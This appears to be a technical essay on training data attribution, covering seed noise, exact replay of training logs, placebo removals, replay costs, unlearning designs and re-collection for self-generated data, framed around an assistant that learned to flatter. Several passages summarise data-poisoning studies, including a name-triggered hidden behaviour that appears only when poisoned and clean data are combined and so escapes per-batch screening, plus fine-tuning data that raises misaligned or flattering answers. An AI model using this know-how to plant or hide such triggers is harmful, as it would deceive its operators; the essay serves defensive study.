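$$\Delta_\xi(z) = f\big(\theta(D\setminus\{z\};\,\xi)\big) - f\big(\theta(D;\,\xi)\big), \qquad \bar\Delta(z) = \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\Delta_\xi(z)\big]$$

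The average $\bar\Delta(z)$ is the expected leave-one-out effect. Critics of single runs argue that attribution should measure this average, and that one value of $\Delta_\xi(z)$ is a poor estimate of it.

*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) provides some of the strongest evidence that effects measured in one run may not generalize to others. K and Søgaard trained small classifiers of handwritten characters on 800 to 1,000 images, then measured each image's effect by comparing runs with and without it from the same starting weights. When they repeated the experiment from other starting weights, the correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.043 for digits and 0.008 for letters, so knowing which images mattered in one run barely helped predict which would matter in the next. Changing only the order of the images also gave low correlations, 0.112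 for digits and 0.004 for letters. K and Søgaard concluded that single-run leave-one-out is not a suitable standard for judging other methods, and proposed averaging over models. Rankings computed by differentiating through one run can also fail to hold for another seed.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) tested how often the effect of a training example can be distinguished from the randomness of training in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*. They trained small image classifiers ten times with each example and ten times without it, and used the last five checkpoints of every run. For each pair of training and test images, they calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if removing the training image had no effect. The table gives the averages.

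| What varied between runs | Handwritten digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Order of the batches | 0.025 | 0.487 |

The usual standard for claiming an effect is a p-value below 0.05. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that most single-example effects cannot be distinguished from noise, and that people should rely on attribution only for the rare combinations where the effect is stable.

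The table is weaker evidence against exact replay than this conclusion suggests. Most of the combinations pair a test image with a largely unrelated training image, so high p-values are expected. The test also measured noise by comparing every model trained with an example to every model trained without it, including models with different random choices. When all the runs began from the same weights, the effects became much clearer for digits but changed little for photographs. That setup is closer to replaying a deployed model, where every run begins from the same checkpoint.

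### Averages and distributions

An average can also hide how much an effect varies between runs. *f-INE* (2025) describes two suspect training examples. Removing the first raises a model's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points in every run, while removing the second raises it by a full point in only one run out of ten, so the average effect is the same. An investigator who tested the second example with a single replay would usually find no effect and occasionally find a large one.

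*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, which the training set determines. It defines an example's influence as how much removing that example changes the distribution. An investigator can measure this change as the shift in the average output, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move the outputs of one distribution to turn it into the other.

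Which example matters most can depend on which of these measures is used. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used a neural network to fit curves to a small set of points. Removing one point shifted the average prediction at a test location more than removing any other. Removing its neighbor hardly shifted the average but made the predictions vary far more between runs. They also found handwritten digits whose removal made a classifier's output vary less between runs, and confirmed this by retraining. An operator might care about data that do not raise the average rate of flattery if, for instance, they make an occasional very flattering model more likely.

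They are less critical of single removals than K and Søgaard are, writing, "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy." Removing one example among many changes the distribution only slightly, so it takes many runs to detect the change.

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, show how many runs a careful measurement can take. They wanted to test their own method of estimating influence against real removals, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on a set of only 1,024 text sequences. They chose fifty of these at random for removal. For each of fifty seeds, they trained one model on all the data and fifty models that each lacked one sequence:

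$$50 \times (1 + 50) = 2{,}550 \text{ models}$$

Within a seed, every run used the same starting weights and the same batches. To remove a sequence, Li and colleagues deleted it from its own batch, which shrank from eight sequences to seven, and left the other batches unchanged. They also turned off dropout and used deterministic algorithms. Each of the 2,500 differences was thus almost the same kind of counterfactual as an exact replay. They then averaged the differences over the seeds. The averaged effects had a rank correlation of 0.397 with the new method's estimates and 0.365 with those of an older method, LoGRA. Averaging makes sense here because a method that predicts the effects of data in general should not be judged on effects specific to one seed.

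How much a single run can say also depends on the task. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, retrained models on many different subsets of their data, several times each. They split every output into an expected value $F$ and noise $\varepsilon$:

$$f(S,\xi) = F(S) + \varepsilon(S,\xi), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}{\mathrm{Var}(F)}$$

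The ratio $\lambda$ is the variance due to chance divided by the variance due to the choice of data. If someone averages $R$ runs for each subset, even a perfect predictor of $F$ can reach a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$ with those averages. The last column below gives this limit for single runs ($R=1$).

| Model and task | $\lambda$ | Highest possible correlation with single runs |
|---|---|---|
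| Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 |
| BERT, QNLI (questions about text) | 0.19 | 0.92 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 (predicting text) | 0.39 | 0.85 |

For the two language models, a single run predicted the expected result fairly well. In such tests, people usually train these models from pretrained weights, which introduces less randomness than starting from random weights. This result is encouraging for an operator who fine-tunes the same assistant every week. But the subsets in these tests differ in a large share of the data. If they differed by only a few conversations, the noise would be much larger relative to the effect.

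### Why one model's history can be the right target

The operator's customers used one particular assistant. If replaying its training without the thirty-first update produces a model that rarely flatters, the update made the difference in that assistant's training run. It might not have done so with another seed, so an average over seeds could be wrong for the assistant the customers used. In the example from *f-INE*, the average effect is a tenth of a point. If the deployed model is the one in ten where the effect is a full point, the average understates it tenfold.

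Nguyen and colleagues agree that it would be reasonable to treat the original model as fixed, because people apply attribution to a specific model in practice. But they think the model without the data would still be uncertain, because retraining could produce many different models. Exact replay removes this uncertainty by defining the model without the data as the single one that the log and the removal rule determine. Other definitions could be used, but this one changes as little as possible.

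However, this answer could mislead if training is so unstable that almost any change to the data might have altered the assistant's tendency to flatter. A replay without the thirty-first update would then show a real difference, and a replay without a week of harmless questions about opening hours might show one just as large. Removing the update would have changed the outcome, but the update's content would have little to do with the change. The shared drift in the GPT-2 models suggests that this could happen in practice.

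### Placebo removals

The operator can check for this by removing data not under suspicion. Suppose the suspect data are 200 conversations in the thirty-first update. The operator draws several other sets of 200 conversations at random from the same update, removes each set in a separate replay, and measures flattery the same way. If the suspect conversations mattered because of what they contain, removing them should change the rate of flattery more than removing the random sets.

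With $K$ placebo removals, of which $b$ have an effect at least as large as the suspect set's, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+K}$$

Reaching a p-value of 0.05 requires at least nineteen placebos, even if the suspect set has the largest effect of all. A few placebos are still worth running, because they indicate how large an effect an arbitrary removal usually has.

The placebo sets should resemble the suspect set in everything except the suspected content. They should have about the same number of tokens, come from the same stretch of training so that their effects have the same time to grow or fade, and be removed by the same rule. Banaei and colleagues matched their documents by source, length and difficulty for the same reason, and Speck and Shepard matched their prose passages by their effect on the gradient.

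The natural placebos for a whole weekly update are the updates just before and after it. Removing the twenty-ninth, thirtieth, thirty-second and thirty-third updates, one at a time, would take 36 weekly training runs on top of the nine for the suspect update. The test is useful even if some of these neighbors are not harmless. If removing each one lowers flattery about as much as removing the thirty-first does, then the thirty-first is not a special case, and either the tendency built up over many weeks or the measure responds to any disturbance. The operator could distinguish these explanations by checking whether all the removals lower flattery or some raise it.

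A placebo can also reveal a faulty measurement. In one group of 278 pairs, Banaei and colleagues had inserted a paper's LaTeX source, while its held-out partner was text extracted from a PDF. The inserted papers seemed recognizable at slightly better than chance. But scores from the twin, which had trained on neither group, already separated the two, with a random member of one group scoring higher than a random member of the other 84% of the time. The difference came from the format. When they scored both groups in the same format, the twin's scores no longer separated them, and they left the faulty comparison out of their main results. The operator can similarly test both models on questions that the suspect conversations should not affect, such as arithmetic. If those answers change as much as the flattery does, the suspect content is probably not the cause.

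### Repeated seeds

Placebos show whether the suspect data stand out within one training history. To find out whether similar data would cause flattery again, the operator has to vary the history. Starting from the checkpoint before the thirty-first update, the operator can reshuffle the data within each week, draw new random numbers for dropout, and train one model with the suspect update and one without it. Each pair takes 19 weekly runs. If the removal had no effect, five pairs would still all agree in direction one time in sixteen, so five pairs provide only preliminary evidence.

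Using the same new seed for both runs in a pair is sensible, but it may not reduce the noise by much. When Speck and Shepard compared the real and the invented passage, matching the runs by seed removed almost none of the variation from their main measurement. An operator should therefore plan the number of pairs as if the runs were independent, and report the spread of the results as well as the average. If compute is limited and there are many removals to compare, the method of Vary and colleagues can help. It estimates the noise from as few as two runs per subset and subtracts its contribution. This matched the accuracy of the usual five runs with between a fifth and half of the retraining.

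Runs that use new seeds after the checkpoint share the same first thirty updates and the same pretraining, so the results apply to the ways this assistant's training could continue from that point. A different base model could respond differently to the same conversations.

The exact replay and the repeated seeds can disagree, and each combination calls for a different response.

| Exact replay, compared with placebos | Pairs with new seeds | Likely explanation | Sensible response |
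|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect update stands out | Consistent effect | The update caused the flattery, and similar data would probably cause it again | Remove the data and screen future updates for more of the same |
| Suspect update stands out | No consistent effect | The update mattered in this history, but only in combination with a particular order or random draws | Replace this model, but do not build a filter around the data |
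| Suspect update does not stand out | Consistent effect | The data encourage flattery, but other updates did as much in this model | Look for what the updates have in common |
| Suspect update does not stand out | No consistent effect | The update probably had little to do with it | Test other suspects |

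## How the cost grows over a long history of updates

Each new suspect needs its own replay, and the price of a replay depends mostly on how early the suspect data came. Take a run of $T$ steps with a checkpoint every $C$ steps and a suspect batch at step $s$. The latest checkpoint that the batch cannot have affected dates from the end of step $C\lfloor (s-1)/C \rfloor$, where the half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The replay therefore covers

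$$R(s) = T - C\left\lfloor \frac{s-1}{C} \right\rfloor$$

steps. With 1,266 steps and a checkpoint every 250, as in Abdullah X's work on Pythia 160M, a suspect batch at step 1,000 requires a replay of 516 steps, because the nearest usable checkpoint dates from step 750. A batch at step 1,001 requires only 266. Wide spacing can add at most $C-1$ steps, so it matters for late batches. For early ones the engineer has to repeat nearly the whole run anyway.

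### Scattered examples

Suspect data often do not sit in one place. If they are spread over the history, the replay has to start before the first of them, and the more there are, the earlier the first is likely to come. Abdullah X calculates the cost for a run with a single pass over the data. Suppose $m$ suspect examples lie at random among $T$ positions. They cut the run into $m+1$ stretches of equal average length, so the first one comes, on average, at position $(T+1)/(m+1)$. Even with a checkpoint immediately before it, the average share of the run to repeat is

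$$\frac{(T+1)\,m}{T\,(m+1)} \approx \frac{m}{m+1}$$

The length of the run hardly matters. The table uses the 20,256 passages of the Pythia experiments.

| Scattered examples | Average position of the first | Average share of the run to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,129 | 50% |
| 20 | 965 | 95.2% |
| 203 | 99 | 99.5% |
| 1,013 | 20 | 99.9% |

The same formula works for weeks. If one customer's conversations turn up in five random weeks out of 52, removing them means repeating about 85% of the year on average. Training with several passes over the data increases the share that must be repeated, because every example then occurs in the first pass. With five passes, removing a single random example means repeating about 90% of the run on average.

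The measured times agree with this. Each removal replay below started from the beginning of the run.

| Model | Original training | Identity replay | Replay with removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, 5% removed | 370 s | 320 s | 311 s |
| Pythia 2.8B, 5% removed | 3,183 s | 3,192 s | 3,136 s |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 10% removed | 1,723 s | 1,720 s | 1,715 s |

For Pythia 2.8B, the first removed passage fell in update 2, and the only usable checkpoint was the starting one. The 47 seconds saved are probably variation in running time, since the reference run of the same removal took 2,979 seconds. Removing 5% of the text should not save much time, because the zero-weight dummies that fill the empty slots go through the model like real text. If an engineer runs the identity replay first, as the procedure requires, the two replays together take about twice as long as the original training.

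### Testing a year of updates one at a time

Suppose the operator of the flattering assistant now has a full year of 52 weekly updates, all equally long, with a checkpoint before each. To remove week $k$, the replay skips that week and repeats the $52-k$ weeks after it. Testing every week separately takes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{52}(52-k) = \frac{52 \times 51}{2} = 1{,}326$$

weekly runs, or 25.5 times the whole year's training. Identity replays of all the weeks add only 52, since each can start from its own checkpoint. The total grows with the square of the number of updates, so after two years it would be 5,356. Finer tests cost far more. If each week has 370 steps and the operator wants to test every step separately, the bill comes to about 9,600 times the year's training.

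Many machines can share this work, although the replay without the first week still takes 51 weekly runs in sequence. These figures assume bit-identical training. Without it, every test needs repeated replays, and Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that halving the error takes four times as many replays.

Storage is a smaller problem. A checkpoint in 32-bit numbers needs 12 bytes per weight, four for the weight itself and four for each of Adam's two averages. For a model with seven billion weights that is 84 gigabytes, and 52 checkpoints take about 4.4 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk. The log adds almost nothing. For Pythia 2.8B, Abdullah X's log and list of identifiers took 4.1 megabytes, or 0.037% of the base checkpoint. (That checkpoint had only about four bytes per weight, probably because Adam's averages are still empty before the first step.)

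An operator short of disk space could keep only every fourth checkpoint. This reduces storage to 1.1 terabytes but makes each replay start 1.5 weeks earlier on average, which raises the total from 1,326 to 1,404 weekly runs. If the weekly updates change only a LoRA adapter with, say, 40 million weights, a full year of checkpoints fits in 25 gigabytes, so computing time rather than storage rules out testing everything.

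### Narrowing the search with saved checkpoints

The operator already has the assistant as it stood after each week, and can give all of these models the same test questions without training anything. Write $\theta_k$ for the weights after week $k$ and $f$ for the measured rate of flattery. The weekly changes add up exactly to the change over the year:

$$f(\theta_{52}) - f(\theta_0) = \sum_{k=1}^{52}\big[f(\theta_k) - f(\theta_{k-1})\big]$$

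It makes sense to test the weeks with a large rise first. If those are weeks 12, 20, 31, 33 and 47, removing each in its own replay takes 40, 32, 21, 19 and 5 weekly runs. The total is 117 runs, or 2.25 times the year's training, compared with 25.5 times for testing every week.

The operator can also shorten the replays by following each removal for only four more weeks. Removing each week in turn then takes 198 weekly runs. This is useful for screening, but it measures the effect on the assistant a month after the removed week, and the effect on the assistant now in service may be smaller or larger. A derivative computed through one replay can score all the weeks together, but only approximately.

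The rise in a behavior during one week can differ from the effect of removing that week's data. If every week of conversations pushed the assistant slightly toward flattery, but the push showed in its answers only once thirty-one weeks had accumulated, measured flattery would stay flat for thirty weeks and jump in week 31. A replay without week 31 would show the same jump one week later. The assistant would flatter about as much at the end of the year, even though week 31 had the year's largest rise.

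Some evidence suggests that a small update can bring out behavior learned in earlier training. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on text expressing emotional distress, a behavior the model was already known to have in hidden form. Changing 5% of the weights produced about as much distress as changing all of them. Two behaviors nobody had reason to expect in the model, answering English questions in Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence, required changing at least 25%. If flattery was already present in the base model, a minor weekly update might bring it out. A replay would then correctly show that the update made a difference, but the operator would be wrong to conclude that the assistant learned flattery from that week's conversations.

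A behavior can also appear because the mechanism that suppresses it is too weak. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) traces a stretch of training in which a language model did worse than chance on a task with repeated names. The model had already learned to copy the repeated name, which was the wrong answer, but its mechanism for suppressing the copy was still weak. Giving the early model the suppressing weights from later in training moved its behavior part of the way toward the mature model's. Most of this history can't be seen in the finished model. Similarly, flattery may rise in a given week because that week's conversations weakened the assistant's habit of correcting people, even if none of them contained flattery.

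### Updates that hide or activate one another

Removing one update at a time can give misleading results when two updates interact. Let $v(S)$ be the final rate of flattery when the history includes the set of updates $S$. A replay without update $A$ measures $v(AB) - v(B)$, which is the effect of $A$ when $B$ is present and can differ from its effect without $B$. The numbers in the table are invented.

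| | Neither | Only A | Only B | Both | Fall without A | Fall without B | Fall without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Redundant | 0% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Jointly necessary | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40 | 40 | 40 |

In the redundant case, replaying the run without one of the two updates leaves the flattery in place, so two single replays suggest that neither update had an effect, although together they caused all of the flattery. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) describes the same problem for clusters of similar training points, where removing one point changes the model very little but removing the whole cluster changes it a lot. Weekly sets of conversations from the same customers are likely to be redundant in this way.

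Testing pairs would reveal the redundancy, but a year has 1,326 pairs of weeks. Suppose the operator has already replayed the year without each week in turn and saved the checkpoints. A replay without weeks 12 and 31 can then start from the checkpoint that the replay without week 12 saved just before week 31. Even with this shortcut, testing every pair takes another 22,100 weekly runs.

Training on each week alone, starting from the model before the first update, is a way to check for redundancy with less compute. It takes 51 weekly runs, because the model with only the first week already exists. If two weeks are redundant, the effect would appear in both of their models. The check would miss effects that need several weeks together, and each week after the first would start from a different model than it did in the real history.

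| Test | Weekly runs | Multiple of the year's training |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the saved checkpoints | 0 | 0 |
| Train on each week alone | 51 | 1 |
| Remove five chosen weeks, one at a time | 117 | 2.25 |
| Remove each week, follow for four weeks | 198 | 3.8 |
| Remove each week, replay to the end | 1,326 | 25.5 |
| Remove each pair of weeks as well | 22,100 more | 425 more |

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) produced a clear case of jointly necessary data in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 ordinary lists, which the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the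 mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never on control prompts.

The extra training steps do not explain this. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture still gave 0%, and training on 100,000 lists of the German kind without any ordinary ones gave at most 4%. Removing the names from every example eliminated the effect.

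Their explanation is that the first 5,000 examples always combine the name Michael with the number task, so training cannot tell which of them goes with German. It tends to link German to the task, which does not come up in ordinary conversation. The ordinary lists show the task without any trace of German, which leaves the name. In a simple regression model of this, the share of the trait that the student shows on prompts with the name is

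$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ is how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ set the penalty for linking the trait to the task and to the name, with $c$ much larger. With the constants that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L = 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones raises it to 0.76.

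A replay without the ordinary lists would cut German answers from 72% to 0%, and so would a replay without the poisoned ones. An investigator who tested the ordinary lists first would find a large, reproducible effect from data with nothing wrong with them. The result also depends on how many examples are removed. With 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned ones gave 18% German answers at the end of training, and 400 gave none. Removing 100 of the 500 would therefore make those 100 look like the whole cause, and this would presumably happen with any 100 the investigator picked.

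The effect also occurs with more worrying behavior. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned the model on answers that game a grading rule, under a system prompt that asked for such answers. After training on only these examples, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When four fifths of the examples were ordinary answers under a normal prompt, the rate was 15.7%.

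These experiments mixed both kinds of data in a single training set. In a history of weekly updates, the poisoned data could come in March and the clean data in July, and the effect of the poisoned data might have faded by then. This is worth testing directly, because screening each week's data in isolation is common and could not catch such a combination.

### When no small part of the data is responsible

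Sometimes the behavior survives the removal of any modest part of the data. In a study on the Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee took OLMo 3 7B from before its assistant fine-tuning and trained a LoRA adapter on about 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of that fine-tuning data. They picked seven behaviors that distinguished the trained model from the starting model, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of a question, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behavior, they ranked the documents with several attribution methods, removed the top 10%, retrained, and compared the result with that of removing a random 10%.

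Targeted removal clearly affected only refusal. For most of the other behaviors, it did no better than random removal, and removing 25% did not change this much. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and a word like "feeling" or "concern", yet removing fifty times as many documents did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often.

Poor attribution methods could explain such a result, so Rosser and Lee tested the same methods on a case where they knew the cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model broadly misaligned, with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove.

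| How they chose the examples | Risky advice among the 6,000 | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | | 18.72% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC, a form of influence function | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Similarity of changes in the model's activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| A language model that read each example | 5,837 | 0.00% |
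| The true source labels | 6,000 | 0.00% |

The language model found 97% of the risky advice, and retraining without the examples it flagged eliminated the misaligned answers. The classifier found only 76%, but removing the examples it flagged still prevented most of the misaligned answers. Both methods can therefore work when a distinct set of examples is responsible, so their failure on the broader behaviors needs another explanation. The table also shows that the risky advice was redundant, since removing a random half of the examples took out half of that advice but left three quarters of the misalignment.

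Rosser and Lee's best guess is that the starting model already had most of these habits as part of an assistant-like character, and that almost any assistant data brings the character out. In support of this, training on coding problems alone brought back the political lean and the both-sides answers. The habits of using bold type and validating feelings came back more weakly, and refusal did not increase. Refusal seems to come from particular documents, since it returned when they trained on the coding problems together with the documents that ranked highest for refusal.

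The evidence comes from one model, a small sample of its data and LoRA training. When Rosser and Lee started from an earlier version of the model, with less assistant-like text in its past, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings. Still, the evidence suggests a possible explanation when an operator replays a year of updates and no single week stands out. The weeks may all be bringing out a tendency that existed before the first of them, in which case the operator would need to look at the base model's training. Training on each week alone would help test this, because if the tendency was already there, even a week of unremarkable data should produce some flattery.

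### Designs that confine an update's influence

Replay takes so much compute because each update builds on the weights left by the one before. A company that expects frequent data removals can train in a way that limits this dependence. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed the best-known design, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), for honoring requests to delete personal data. The company divides its data into $S$ shards, trains one model on each, and combines their answers by voting. It also divides each shard into $R$ slices. The shard's model trains on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on, with a checkpoint after each stage. To remove an example, the company retrains only that shard's model, starting from the last checkpoint before the example's slice was added.

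In the best case the example sits in the last slice. The stages train on $1, 2, \dots, R$ slices, so the last stage accounts for $2/(R+1)$ of the shard's work, and the shard for $1/S$ of the total. Removal is then faster than full retraining by a factor of

$$\frac{(R+1)\,S}{2}$$

With the 20 shards and 50 slices that Bourtoule and colleagues used, this is 510. The gains they measured were much smaller because they handled several requests, which fell in different shards. The speed-up was 4.63 for 8 requests on a dataset of purchases, 2.45 for 18 on photographs of house numbers, and 1.36 for 39 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On average, 39 random requests fall in about 17 of the 20 shards. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time once there are three times as many requests as shards.

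Each model trains on only a small part of the data, which can make it less accurate. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on the two easier tasks but by 19.45 points on ImageNet. Starting from a pretrained model reduced the drop in accuracy on hard tasks to about two points, which is encouraging for companies that only fine-tune.

The operator could make each week's data a shard. Leaving a week out of the vote would then take no training. But every question would have to go to 52 models. With seven billion 16-bit weights each, they would fill 728 gigabytes of memory.

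Adapters take up far less space. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that gives each slice of the data its own LoRA layer inside one model. The first slice trains the top layer. The program then freezes that layer, trains the next one down on the first two slices, and so on. To remove data from a slice, the company switches off that slice's layer and all those trained after it. Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned this way on general instructions, scored 43.6 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 43.3 after ordinary fine-tuning. On TruthfulQA, a test of avoiding common falsehoods, it scored 43.0, compared with 46.3.

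Switching off week 31 and everything after it does little to answer the operator's question, because the checkpoint from before week 31 already gives a model without those weeks. Removing week 31 alone requires a copy of the model in which that week came last. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues train several copies with the slices in different orders, so that most deletions leave at least one useful copy. On a small image dataset, 1,000 deletions took a twenty-fifth as long in total as with full retraining, and a little over a third as long as with SISA. However, the extra copies must be trained before the first deletion request, and a model with 32 layers has room for at most 32 slices.

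*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) keeps each private dataset's contribution fully separate. The method starts from a frozen model trained on public data. Each owner of a private dataset then trains one new expert alongside the frozen model, together with a short list of numbers that determines when the router uses that expert. To remove a dataset, the company deletes its expert and that list, since no other weights depend on the data. With seven datasets, including news, code and Reddit posts, the combined model scored 41% higher on average than the public model, and 10.1% higher than earlier ways of merging separately trained models.

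The experts are trained separately, so the router learns to choose between each expert and the public model, but never between two experts. This may be good enough when one expert is trained on code and another on news. Fifty-two weeks of conversations with the same kinds of customers would produce fifty-two very similar experts, and it is unclear how well the router would choose among them. The model would also grow every week as another expert is added.

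If each week's piece of the model is trained separately, interactions between weeks take little compute to study. The operator could switch off each of the 1,326 pairs of weeks in turn and would only need to run the test questions each time. But the results would apply only to the modular assistant, and an assistant trained on one week after another cannot be converted into a modular one afterward. Separate training also prevents later data from correcting what the model learned from earlier data, because each piece is trained without the earlier updates.

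## When the model produced its own later training data

Replaying a log trains the changed model on the same later data as the original model. This is reasonable if the data came from elsewhere, such as a purchased collection of documents, but a model often produces some of its own training data. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring program or a second model rewards the good ones, and training makes those answers more likely. The updated model then writes the next round of answers. Companies also have models write their own fine-tuning examples. The flattering assistant trains every week on conversations it helped write.

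Suppose the thirty-first update made that assistant flatter its users. Its flattering replies then became part of the training data for the following weeks. An engineer who replays the log without the thirty-first update still trains the model on these replies, although an assistant without that update might never have written them. The flattery can therefore return during the replay, which makes the update's effect look smaller than it was.

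The one-weight run, in which each step moves $\theta$ part of the way toward a number, illustrates the problem. The first two batches are again 4 and 8, which take $\theta$ from 0 to 2 and then to 5. This time the model writes the last batch itself by outputting its current weight, 5, so the last step leaves $\theta$ at 5. If the replay skips the update on the 8, $\theta$ is still 2 before the last step, and the logged 5 moves it a quarter of the way from 2 to 5, to 2.75. But a model at 2 would have written a 2 and stayed there. The 8 therefore raised the final weight by 2.25 if the last batch comes from the log, and by 3 if the changed model writes it.

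### Replay and re-collection

In *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, Amit Kiran Rege defines both of these effects. Let $z_k$ be the data of round $k$, $\theta_k$ the weights before that round, and $w_k$ a number that scales how much the model learns from the data, normally 1. The original run follows

$$z_k \sim K_k(\cdot \mid \theta_k, z_{1:k-1}), \qquad \theta_{k+1} = U_k(\theta_k, z_k, w_k)$$

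where $U_k$ is the training in round $k$, and $K_k$ gives the probability of each possible set of new data, given the current model and everything recorded so far. To remove round $s$, set $w_s = 0$. In every later round, the changed weights $\theta'$ then follow one of two rules:

$$\text{Replay:}\quad \theta'_{k+1} = U_k(\theta'_k, z_k, 1)$$

$$\text{Re-collection:}\quad z'_k \sim K_k(\cdot \mid \theta'_k, z_{1:s}, z'_{s+1:k-1}), \qquad \theta'_{k+1} = U_k(\theta'_k, z'_k, 1)$$

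With $T$ rounds and a measured output $f$, the two effects are

$$\Delta_{\text{rep}} = f(\theta'_{T+1}) - f(\theta_{T+1}), \qquad \Delta_{\text{rec}} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(\theta'_{T+1})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(\theta_{T+1})\big]$$

Re-collection involves new random draws, so its effect is a difference between two averages, both taken with the data fixed up to and including round $s$. The suspect conversations still took place, but the model learned nothing from them.

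Replay tests whether the update directly caused the flattery, because it changes the update and leaves all the later data as they were, whereas re-collection tests whether the flattery would have happened anyway. Either method can show a larger effect than the other. If customers reward flattery every week, an assistant without the thirty-first update might have picked up the habit a few weeks later, so replay could show a large effect and re-collection almost none. Or the update might have made the assistant only slightly more flattering at first, with most of the growth coming from training on its own replies. Replay would then show a small effect and re-collection a large one.

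Replaying the log may not be enough to repair a model, because the replayed model still trains on every flattering reply that the original wrote after week 31. A company that wants to deploy the replayed model may therefore have to remove or regenerate those replies too.

### An example with opposite signs

Let $c$ be one possible sequence of later data. Write $P(c)$ and $P'(c)$ for its probability with and without the suspect data, and $f(c)$ and $f'(c)$ for the final output after training on it. Then

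$$\Delta_{\text{rec}} = \underbrace{\sum_c P(c)\,[f'(c) - f(c)]}_{\text{expected replay}} + \underbrace{\sum_c [P'(c) - P(c)]\,f'(c)}_{\text{correction}}$$

The first sum is the effect that replays would show, averaged over all the logs the original system might have produced. The second is a correction for the change in which data the model would go on to produce. Rege proves the corresponding result for a small change in $w_s$, where the correction depends on how fast the probabilities change with $w_s$. The correction is zero if the removal does not affect which data come next, or if all the possible data lead to the same final output.

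The correction can be large enough to reverse the sign. Rege shows this with a two-armed bandit, a learner that repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. It picks the left machine with probability $p$. If the machine it picks pays out, it updates the log-odds of choosing left:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \;\leftarrow\; \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \begin{cases} \eta/p & \text{if left paid} \\ -\eta/(1-p) & \text{if right paid}\end{cases}$$

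Dividing by the probability of the choice makes the step larger when an unlikely choice wins. The learner starts at $p = 1/4$, picks left and wins. With a learning rate of $(\ln 3)/4$, or about 0.27, this win raises $p$ to exactly $1/2$. The learner then plays one more round. The output of interest is its probability of choosing left after that round.

In Rege's proof, the weight of the first win changes only slightly, and the right-hand machine pays slightly less often than the left-hand one. The reversal is easier to follow if both machines always pay and the learner ignores the first win completely. The table uses a learning rate of 1.5 in the second round.

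| Second choice | Chance of it, with the first win | Chance of it, without | Final $p$, with the first win | Final $p$, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 50% | 25% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Right | 50% | 75% | 4.7% | 4.3% |

Replay keeps the second choice from the log. Averaged over the two equally likely logs, removing the first win raises the final probability of choosing the left machine from 50% to 51.8%, so the win seems to have turned the learner slightly away from that machine. This happens because, when the logged choice is left, replay has to apply its update at $p = 1/4$, where the choice is less likely and the update is twice as large as in the original run.

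Under re-collection, a learner at $p = 1/4$ usually picks the right machine instead, and the average final probability falls to 28.1%. The first win in fact made the learner much more likely to pick the left machine in the long run. The expected replay effect is +1.8 percentage points and the correction is −23.7, for a total of −21.9.

The learning rate in this example is far higher than is usual in language-model training, since a single win can take the learner from 50% to 95%. The example proves that the signs can differ, but it does not show how often they do in practice.

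### When the log is enough

Running more replays does not solve the problem in general. Rege imagines an investigator who knows the probability of every possible future in the unmodified system and the result of replaying each one with any weight on the suspect data. Even this investigator cannot always work out the re-collection effect.

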